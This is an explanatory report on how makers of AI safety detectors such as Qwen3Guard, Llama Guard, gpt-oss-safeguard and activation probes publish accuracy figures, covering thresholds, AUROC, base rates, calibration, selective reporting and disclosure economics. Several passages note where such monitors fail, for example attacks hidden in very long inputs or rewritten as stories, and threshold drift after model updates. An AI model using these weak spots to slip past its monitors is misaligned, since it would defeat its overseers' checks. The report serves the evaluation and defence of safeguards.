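# How developers of AI safety detectors report their own accuracy, and how outsiders can check it

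## What a claim about a safety detector consists of

A safety detector is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags anything its developer counts as unsafe. That may be a request for help with a cyberattack, an answer that supplies the help, or a web page with hidden commands for an AI agent that visits it. Companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) place detectors around them because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some. A flag can block the exchange, trigger a slower and more expensive check, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers tend to sum up a detector's accuracy in one or two numbers, and most published numbers come from whoever built the detector.

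Detectors differ in what they read and in who holds them. A guard model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a verdict on a text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an openly released family of guard models with a third verdict, "controversial". A moderation service does similar work through a company's interface. The customer sends in a text and gets back a rating, but never holds the model. OpenAI's service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen harm categories and an overall "flagged" verdict. Microsoft's service grades four categories at four levels of severity. For text models that customers deploy from its catalogue, Microsoft by default filters content rated "medium" or higher.

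An injection filter is usually a small classifier designed to detect text meant to override an AI system's instructions. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard is one example. An activation probe takes as input the internal numerical state of a language model, rather than text. The model computes this state anyway while processing a prompt, so running the probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

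### From a prompt to a decision

One of the harmless test prompts in that work asks for an explanation of how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. A student might ask this, and so might somebody planning a break-in. A guard model that reads the prompt computes a number, called a logit, for each word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits $z$ of the two verdict words into a score:

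$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe", which gives a score $s$ of 0.31. The detector flags the prompt if $s$ is above a threshold $\tau$. The same model would therefore let the student's question be answered at a threshold of 0.5 but flag it at 0.3.

A probe computes its score differently. The language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. The simplest probes multiply each list by a set of learned weights, average the results over the prompt and convert the average to a score from 0 to 1. The comparison with the threshold is the same.

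Setting the threshold requires a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimised a weighted average of errors on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions like the one about Equifax. A developer with other priorities could set a different threshold for the same probe and publish quite different error rates.

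### Error rates, operating points and AUROC

To measure those error rates, a tester runs the detector on inputs that people (or another model) have labelled harmful or harmless, and counts the flags in each group:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{harmful inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmful inputs}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

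A detector's true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called an operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so neither means much alone. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that reads a model's internal states while the model answers. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of one model's harmless calibration answers, the monitor flagged 77% of the harmful ones within the first sixteen tokens it watched. With a 10% limit, it flagged 90%.

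AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is an attempt to describe a detector without picking a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

for one harmful and one harmless input drawn at random, with ties counting half. Say three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs, and the harmful prompt has the higher score in ten of them, so AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 on the same seven prompts gives a detection rate of two in three and a false-alarm rate of one in four.

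AUROC has the advantage that nobody can improve it by choosing a convenient threshold, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged and can push harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed and replaced the underlying language model with an updated one. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18.

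AUROC also averages over false-alarm rates too high for any operator to accept. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* lists both AUROC and the detection rate at 1% false alarms. On English prompts, the first version of the filter had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 21.2% of attacks at that rate, while the second had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.5%. Both versions would look excellent to a reader who saw only the AUROC. The detection rate can rise even more steeply with a small increase in false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals). The detector caught 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

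### Why one per cent is a lot

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most prompts in real traffic are harmless. To see why this matters, suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
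|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or about 9%. This share has a name, precision, and with $\pi$ for the proportion of harmful prompts in the traffic it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

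On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 99%, if both error rates carry over. Developers of guard models often publish F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which would also be much higher on the balanced test set (0.97) than on the traffic (0.16). For even half of the flags on that traffic to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.095%.

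Whether 9% is bad depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the user, the service turns away more than ten innocent people for each harmful request it stops. If it only triggers a second check, that check covers 95% of the harmful prompts by examining about 1% of the traffic, which is a good tradeoff. Kramár and colleagues built such a two-stage system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the uncertain ones. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

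### Two things called calibration

Developers use "calibrated" in two senses, and a detector can be calibrated in one of them and not in the other.

Probability calibration is agreement between a detector's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the detector is well calibrated, then of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of correct verdicts and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

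$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An invented guard model with 1,000 verdicts might give this (with two possible verdicts, confidence in the chosen one never falls below 0.5, so the lower bins are empty):

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
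| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.072 |

The last column adds up to 0.104, an error of 10.4%. The model is overconfident in every bin, and most of the error comes from the top one, where it is nearly certain but wrong in 15 cases out of 100. Liu and colleagues measured average errors above 10% for every guard model they tested, so the example is not extreme.

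Threshold calibration has nothing to do with whether scores are honest probabilities. It means setting the threshold on sample data so that the false-alarm rate meets a target $\alpha$. The tester scores a set $C$ of harmless prompts and takes the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores, which Tehabsim and colleagues write as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{\,s(x) : x \in C\,\}\bigr)$$

To target a false-alarm rate of 1%, a developer can score 1,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold at a score that only ten of them exceed. This requires no harmful examples, and the scores can be on any scale because only their order matters. The resulting false-alarm rate applies to prompts like those in the sample, and the same threshold often produces a higher rate on other kinds of traffic.

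The two senses of "calibrated" are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced "calibrated scores" that better represent the probability of a policy violation, but gave no calibration error. In a forum post on the same release, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI said that thresholds customers had set on one model "should work very similarly" on later ones. That is partly right. If scores are true probabilities, at least 80% of flags at a threshold of 0.8 are correct in every model version. But the number of harmful or harmless prompts that score above 0.8 can still change between versions. A detector that gave every prompt in the million a score of 0.001 would have perfectly calibrated probabilities but catch nothing at a threshold of 0.8. OpenAI is more careful in its current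 documentation, where it warns customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### The fingerprint

An operating point is still an average over whatever the test set happened to contain. Take two invented detectors, each tested on equal numbers of prompts of each type:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, weapons requests | 95% | 55% |
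| Detection rate, self-harm | 55% | 95% |
| Average detection rate | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate, English | 1% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate, Hindi | 5% | 1% |
| Average false-alarm rate | 3% | 3% |

Detectors A and B perform equally well on average, but A would work badly for a counselling service whose users write in Hindi, as would B for a chemicals supplier with English-speaking customers.

The field has no standard term for the full error profile that distinguishes one detector from another, so this report uses "fingerprint". A fingerprint consists of both error rates, broken down by harm type, input type, language and threshold, together with the detector's calibration. Developers seldom publish all of this, but Kramár and colleagues give separate error rates for nine kinds of input. Their simplest probe had a weighted test error of only 6.18%, even though it missed 99.13% of attacks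 placed inside very long inputs. The weighted error stayed low because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe they selected for further work missed 3.03% of the same long attacks but 42.46% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### What has to stand beside the figure

In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company lists one number for each harm category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The number is AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. A detector that guessed at random would get an AUPRC of about the share of harmful examples in the test set. So 0.637 is a strong result if one example in a hundred was threatening harassment, and a weak one if half of them were. OpenAI links to the public dataset, so a determined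 reader can go and count; the sheet itself has no sample sizes, thresholds or false-alarm rates. Without the following facts a reader cannot interpret an accuracy figure:

- The version of the detector and, for a probe, of the language model it reads. OpenAI's sheet does well on this point, because it covers a dated model, whereas a customer who calls "omni-moderation-latest" gets whichever model is current.
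- The threshold, with the rule and the sample that the developer used to set it.
- The test data: where the harmful and the harmless examples came from, in what proportion, and whether anyone else can obtain them. Meta measured the figures for its injection filter on a private benchmark.
- The labelling policy, meaning what counted as harmful. Meta's filter treats a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it could do any harm. With Qwen3Guard the user decides whether "controversial" means unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team found that on ToxicChat, a public test set, the largest model's F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode; on another, Aegis, it was 91.4 strict and 76.0 loose.
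- The sample size, separately for harmful and harmless inputs. For *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a test of guard models on instructions to robots, the researchers reset each threshold on 71 harmless instructions. One flag among 71 is 1.4%, so a target of 1% was out of reach, and by the usual 95% interval a single flag in a sample of that size fits a true false-alarm rate of anything from under 0.1% to about 7.6%.

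## How a developer's choices raise the published figure

Each fact on that list reflects a choice by the developer, and most of these choices can raise the published figure without the developer saying anything false. The developer picks the test sets, the harm categories, the labelling policy, the threshold, the metric, the detectors to compare against, the training data and the version to test. Some of these choices affect the figure much more than others, and developers' own tables are often detailed enough to show by how much.

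### Which prompts and which harms

Developers can raise their published figure by choosing which test sets to report, because test sets vary widely in difficulty. The model card for ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard*, a 2026 guard model made by further training Qwen3Guard, gives the detection rates of seven guard models on twelve sets of harmful prompts. The original Qwen3Guard caught 64.8% of the prompts in its worst set and 98.4% in its best, with an average of 85.9% across all twelve. A developer who published only its three best results would have reported an average of 98.2%. ZJU-Safety published all twelve, including one set where its own detector caught 75.6%.

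The choice of harmless prompts also affects the published figure. ZJU-Safety measured false alarms on eleven sets of ordinary questions, such as school science and arithmetic. On average, each of the seven detectors passed between 98.9% and 100% of these, so the test can barely distinguish a careful detector from one that flags anything with a dangerous word in it. XSTest, one of the twelve sets on which ZJU-Safety measured detection, also contains harmless prompts that would have made a harder test. Meta compared false-alarm rates on XSTest in the model card for *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

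A developer can also increase its lead over rivals by adding a harm category they don't cover. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes "politically sensitive topics" in its policy, meaning deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. The Qwen Team built an in-house set of 1,412 Chinese prompts on these topics, and the score on this set makes up a third of the average for Chinese prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 88.6 on the set, the best rival (PolyGuard) has 48.3, and the other six are all below 20. Including the set raises Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard in the average from 4.9 points to 16.7. An operator who has to filter political falsehoods needs this comparison, but for anyone else it mostly measures whether the rivals' developers had set out to catch them. The nearest category in Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer guard model, covers only false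 information about electoral systems and voting.

### Whose definition of harm

According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Llama Guard 4's F1 on English text is 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. When the Qwen Team tested both detectors, Llama Guard 4 scored lower in all six averages the team published for prompts and responses. On English prompts it averaged 75.9 to Llama Guard 3's 79.4, and on English responses it averaged 67.5 to Llama Guard 3's 70.7.

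Both results may well be correct. Meta used an in-house test set organised by the same harm categories it had trained the detector on, whereas the Qwen Team used mostly public sets, whose makers had their own definitions of harm. For example, Meta counts specialised medical, legal or financial advice as a hazard, so flags on such advice would count as false alarms on a test set whose makers considered it harmless. The Qwen Team found similar mismatches with WildGuard, another guard model, which fits the labels of one public set well but is far too strict for those of another.

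Some newer detectors read a written policy along with the text and judge the text by it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models of this kind. For the ToxicChat test, OpenAI wrote a short prompt by hand, adapted from some of its internal policies, and the larger model got an F1 of 79.3%. A different wording would probably have given a different figure. A developer who tried five wordings and published the best result would be tuning the detector to the test without changing the model.

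### Threshold and metric

Setting the threshold on the test set also raises the published figure, because the developer gets the threshold that happens to suit those prompts. Customers can't choose a threshold this way, since their traffic arrives without labels.

Qwen3Guard has two settings, strict and loose, and the Qwen Team calculated each model's average from whichever setting did better on each test set. On English prompts, this gives the largest model 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard at 87.0. With one setting throughout, the same table gives it 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), and PolyGuard leads. The Qwen Team discloses its method in a note under the table, and there is an argument for it, since the test sets follow different policies and a real customer would also pick the setting that fits. But the rivals got only one setting each. On English responses the choice hardly matters, because the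 strict setting alone averages 83.6 against a published 83.9, and both are ahead of the best rival's 79.9.

The choice of metric can make an even larger difference. OpenAI reports 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model in one table and 82.9% in a later one. The higher figure is F1 on a public dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. The lower is accuracy on an internal test where the model judges each text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every verdict is right. A detector that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right for only 47% of texts.

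A developer may also change metrics between versions. The abstract of *Granite Guardian* (2024), the paper on IBM's family of guard models, leads with AUROC, which it calls AUC. For IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, released in April 2026, the summary page at the distributor Ollama gives a single F1 of 0.79 for safety. A reader cannot tell from an AUROC and an F1 whether the detector improved. However, the page also gives version 3.3's F1 of 0.81, so the newer version is slightly worse on this measure.

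### Rivals, training data and versions

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard only with other OpenAI models. It noted that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, but included none in its tables. Meta left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 card because, it said, they follow different policies and can't be compared directly. That objection is fair for guard models with a fixed policy of their own, but weaker for general-purpose models, which can be given Meta's policy in the prompt. Meta had tested GPT-4 this way for *Llama Guard 3 8B* and reported that its own detector performed better.

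A developer that compares its detector with rivals also chooses the rivals' settings. ZJU-Safety compared DARWIN-Guard with Qwen3Guard without stating whether it counted the verdict "controversial" as a flag. If it did not, the reported detection rates for Qwen3Guard are lower than a user would get in strict mode, which does count it. ZJU-Safety also used Llama Guard 3 as a rival, though Llama Guard 4 had been out since 2025. The older model was the stronger opponent in the Qwen Team's results, so this choice probably did not favor DARWIN-Guard.

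Training data that resembles the test data can raise a score even if the two share no prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training chat models on a fixed amount of data and varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. As the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit.

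Training a guard model on one half of a public dataset could likewise raise its score on the other half. ZJU-Safety trained DARWIN-Guard on jailbreak strategies, some from outside sources and some generated by its own software, and tested it on public jailbreak collections. The model card has no information on how much the training strategies overlap with those in the test collections. The obvious check would be to test the model on newly written prompts.

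Finally, the developer may have tested something other than what the customer runs. The Qwen Team's summary chart shows results for the models that judge a finished response. The team reports that the streaming version, which checks a response as it is being written, does somewhat worse. The gpt-oss-safeguard models can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. OpenAI gives results at all three levels for a general knowledge test in 14 languages, but doesn't state which level it used for its classification results. The sample code on the DARWIN-Guard card loads the model from a different account than the one that hosts the card. The two copies may be identical, but nothing on the card confirms it.

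### What four developers publish

| | Qwen3Guard (generative models) | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | DARWIN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main metric | F1 | Detection rate, false-alarm rate, F1 | F1, exact-match accuracy | Detection rate |
| Threshold or setting | Both modes shown | Not given | Reasoning effort not given | Rivals' settings not given |
| False-alarm rate | Not given; precision plotted for four test sets | 3% to 11%, in-house test set | Not given | 0.0% on average, easy questions only |
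| Results by harm category | Only for naming the right category | One average over 13 categories | Only for use as a chatbot | Not given |
| Rivals | Seven guard models | Meta's own earlier models | OpenAI's own models | Six guard models |

For these detectors, none of the four developers gives a false-alarm rate on real traffic, a calibration error or a confidence interval. OpenAI comes closest to giving a confidence interval when it notes that a 0.1-point difference between two of its models is not statistically significant.

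Of the four documents, Meta's has the least flattering figures, but it is the only one from which a customer can estimate how the detector would perform in use. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English responses with a false-alarm rate of 11%, and only 43% of harmful responses in seven other languages, 2 points less than its predecessor. If one response in 1,000 were harmful and both English rates carried over, about 0.6% of flags would be correct. The real share may be higher, because the harmless examples in a safety test are often harder than everyday traffic, and Meta doesn't describe its own. Much of the gap between Meta's F1 of 61% and the Qwen Team's 90.0% comes from the test sets, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how much worse Meta's detector is. In the Qwen Team's own tests on English responses, Llama Guard 4 scored 67.5% and the Qwen Team's detector scored 83.9%.

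### The gain from picking the best of k results

Publishing only the best results raises a figure by an amount that anyone can estimate. Suppose a detector's measured detection rates on $k$ test sets are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In standard units, the largest of $k$ draws is below $z$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and its average follows, with $\varphi$ for the normal density:

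$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \mu + \sigma\, m_k$$

Take a detector with a true average detection rate of 80%. Its developer runs ten test sets of 200 harmful prompts each, and the sets differ in real difficulty by a standard deviation of 8 points. (This is a cautious assumption: in ZJU-Safety's table, the detection rates of Qwen3Guard have a standard deviation of 10.6 points across the twelve sets.) Chance adds some spread, because 200 prompts are only a sample:

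$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{8^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 8.5 \text{ points}$$

| Test sets run | $m_k$ | Expected result on the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 84.8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 93.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95.8% |

With ten sets, the best result averages about 93%. A developer who wants to look thorough can publish the best three, which together average about 89%. The second and third highest of ten draws are on average 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, which brings the average for the top three to 1.07.

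The normal approximation slightly overstates the gain here because it allows detection rates above 100%. In this model, the best of ten exceeds 100% about 9% of the time. The gain would also be smaller if the test sets shared prompts or sources, because they would not be independent.

Larger test sets would barely help, because most of the spread in scores comes from real differences in difficulty between the sets. With 2,000 prompts in each set instead of 200, the best of ten would still show about 92%. A re-run can miss the problem for the same reason. If an outsider wrote new prompts of exactly the same kind as those in the winning set, the detector would catch about 91.6% of them, because only 1.5 of the 13 extra points were luck. That result would almost match the published figure, even though the detector catches only 80% across the full range of prompts.

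### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI concerns chat models. Chatbot Arena scores models by its visitors' votes, and companies advertise their positions on its leaderboard. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues sampled the site's contests between models from January to March 2025 and counted the models that companies were testing under false names. Meta had 27 before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of these private variants. The paper's conference abstract describes one company that tested 27 variants and then made only one model public, which ranked second.

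Singh and colleagues used the argument above to show that the best of several scores is too high on average, and simulated how much a company could gain. In one passage they estimate a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the first estimate requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27, so they cannot both describe the same simulation. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, made a related objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, writing that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that their result followed from that choice. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

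The researchers also ran a live test. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. If those margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, chance alone would put two identical copies about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company that can submit two identical copies and keep the higher score would still gain about 6 points on average from this noise, much less than the simulations suggest.

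New votes remove this kind of gain, because the published model keeps competing and its lucky start averages out. The gain from choosing a variant that visitors really do prefer remains, which LMArena considers acceptable because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This defence is reasonable for model variants, because the public gets the better one, but it doesn't apply to a developer who reports its best score from ten test sets, because the customer gets the same detector whichever set is used.

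LMArena also disputed the charge of secrecy. It wrote that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed its submissions. The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per company. LMArena proposed the milder step of marking scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if more than ten models had gone through private testing in parallel.

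Both remedies require an operator who knows how many variants each company has tried. When a developer tests a safety detector on its own computers, no outsider knows that number, $k$, so readers cannot work out how much to subtract from the published figure.

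## Why unfavourable results go unpublished

Readers who don't know how many tests a developer ran could protect themselves by assuming the worst about any result they can't find. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers reasoned this way, sellers would publish everything they knew, even if no law required it. Detector developers leave out a great deal, so at least one premise of the argument must be false for them.

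When a figure is missing, the developer may have hidden a bad result, skipped the test or never thought to run it. Unless a document shows which of these happened, any claim about the developer's motive is an inference from its incentives.

### The argument that silence should not pay

Suppose 100 developers have run the same test, their results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay in proportion to the result they expect. (The results can be ranks, so that 0.35 means better than 35% of detectors.) If nobody published, buyers would expect 0.5 from everyone, and each developer with a better result would gain by publishing it. The average among the remaining developers would then be 0.25, so those above 0.25 would gain by publishing too. That would lower the average to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the worst developer had no reason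 to publish.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet about the number of apples in a box, or say that there are "at least six", but may not lie. Buyers can conclude that "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports a detection rate of "over 90%" probably did not measure 97%. Grossman was mainly interested in a seller without competitors, who would seem most able to withhold information, and found that even this seller discloses everything.

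Applied to detectors, the argument needs all of these premises:

- The developer has a result, and buyers know that it has one.
- The developer can't publish a false result, either because the law forbids it or because the developer guarantees the figure and anyone can check it for free.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Buyers agree on which results are better.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and the developer expects them to.

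Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. He pointed out that this version relies on the extreme assumption that buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". For a detector, buyers would have to know $k$, the number of tests the developer ran.

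Milgrom also considered buyers who have time for only a few results. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and buyers assume the others are no better than the worst one shown. If a model card had room for three results out of ten and listed 98%, 95% and 92%, a careful buyer would assume the other seven were at most 92%. This buyer wouldn't be fooled, but couldn't tell whether the detector had scored 90% or 60% on the other seven tests.

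### Costs of publishing

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia studied in 1983 what happens if disclosure has a cost. Say that publishing costs the developer an amount $c$, on the same scale as the results, and that everyone knows all developers have tested. A developer with result $x$ gets $x - c$ if it publishes. If all those below some cut-off $t$ stay silent, buyers value a silent developer at the average of that group, $t/2$. The developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between the two:

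$$t - c = \frac{t}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 2c$$

If proving a result costs 0.1, every developer with a result below 0.2 stays silent. A developer with a result of 0.15 would rather let buyers assume its result is 0.1 than pay 0.1 to prove otherwise. Buyers know that all the detectors with unpublished results are poor, but not which are the worst.

### Detectors that nobody may have tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not change their firms' future earnings. In his model, outsiders don't know whether a manager has the information. Some managers don't have it and can't prove that they don't, so those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

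Now suppose that only 70 of the 100 developers have tested their detectors and that publishing is free. The other 30 have nothing to publish, and their detectors average 0.5. If buyers valued a silent developer's detector at 0.5, the 35 developers with results below 0.5 would stay silent too. The average among the silent would then be about 0.37, so developers with results between 0.37 and 0.5 would do better to publish. This would lower the average again, but only slightly, because the 30 untested detectors still average 0.5. The process stops when the average reaches about 0.35.

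To find the stopping point directly, let $p$ be the share of developers that have tested. The silent group consists of a share $1-p$ with an average of ½ and a share $pt$ with an average of $t/2$. At the cut-off, publishing and silence are worth the same:

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + pt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

| Developers that have tested | Cut-off below which they stay silent | Silent developers, as a share of all | Share of the silent that are hiding a result |
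|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 55% | 45% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The cut-off falls slowly as testing becomes more common. Even if 99% of developers have tested, those with detectors in the bottom 9% can stay silent and pass for the 1% that haven't. Buyers do not overpay on average, because they value the silent group correctly as a whole. Developers that haven't tested lose, because in the 70% case their detectors are valued at 0.35 when they should be valued at 0.5. Any buyer who ends up with one of the worst detectors also loses.

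In the model, developers also have a reason to test. In the 70% case, a developer that tests, publishes a good result and hides a bad one is worth 0.56 on average, compared with 0.35 if it never tests. More testing would lower the cut-off, but only if the developers that test have no other reason to withhold their results.

### Buyers who are not suspicious enough

Even when every developer tests its detector and can disclose the result for free, withholding a bad result benefits the developer if some buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs to find out whether senders stayed silent by mistake or because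 they expected to gain from it.

In an experimental game, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about missing information, at least without repeated feedback. But the game was abstract, and a company that buys a detector for a large service may employ specialists who know what a missing number could mean.

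It takes only a minority of trusting buyers to stop the unravelling. Suppose all developers have tested, and a share $n$ of buyers treat a silent developer as average while the rest draw the right conclusion. The value of silence is then a mixture of the two views:

$$t = n\cdot\frac{1}{2} + (1-n)\cdot\frac{t}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{n}{1+n}$$

If one buyer in four is trusting, every developer with a result below 0.2 stays silent.

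### When a chosen result still informs

A developer that publishes its best result gives readers a figure that is too high, but they may still learn more from it than from a result picked at random. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) worked out when this happens by comparing a reader who sees $n$ random observations with one who sees the $n$ highest of $k$ observations and knows they are the highest.

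When only the best result is published and the noise is normally distributed, a reader who knows how many results it was chosen from can estimate the true average more accurately than from one random result. The upper tail of a normal distribution is thin, so the best of several results varies less than a single random one. The detector in the earlier example has a true average detection rate of 80%, and its results have a standard deviation of 8.5 points between test sets. The best of ten results is about 13 points too high on average, but a reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract the 13 points. The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 8.5 for a random result.

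With exponentially distributed noise, selection hurts the reader because the longer upper tail makes the best of ten vary about 1.24 times as much as one random draw. Di Tillio and colleagues found that the border between the two cases is the Gumbel distribution, for which selection raises the result without changing how much it varies. For a noise distribution $F$, a larger $k$ always helps if $-\log F$ is log-concave and always hurts if $-\log F$ is log-convex. Detection rates can't exceed 100%, which keeps their upper tail short, so they probably behave like the normal case.

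This gives some support to developers that lead with their best figure, but only if the reader knows $k$. A reader who thinks $k$ could be anything from 1 to 20 might need to subtract anything from 0 to 16 points. Publishing all ten results would be better still, because their average has an error of only 2.7 points.

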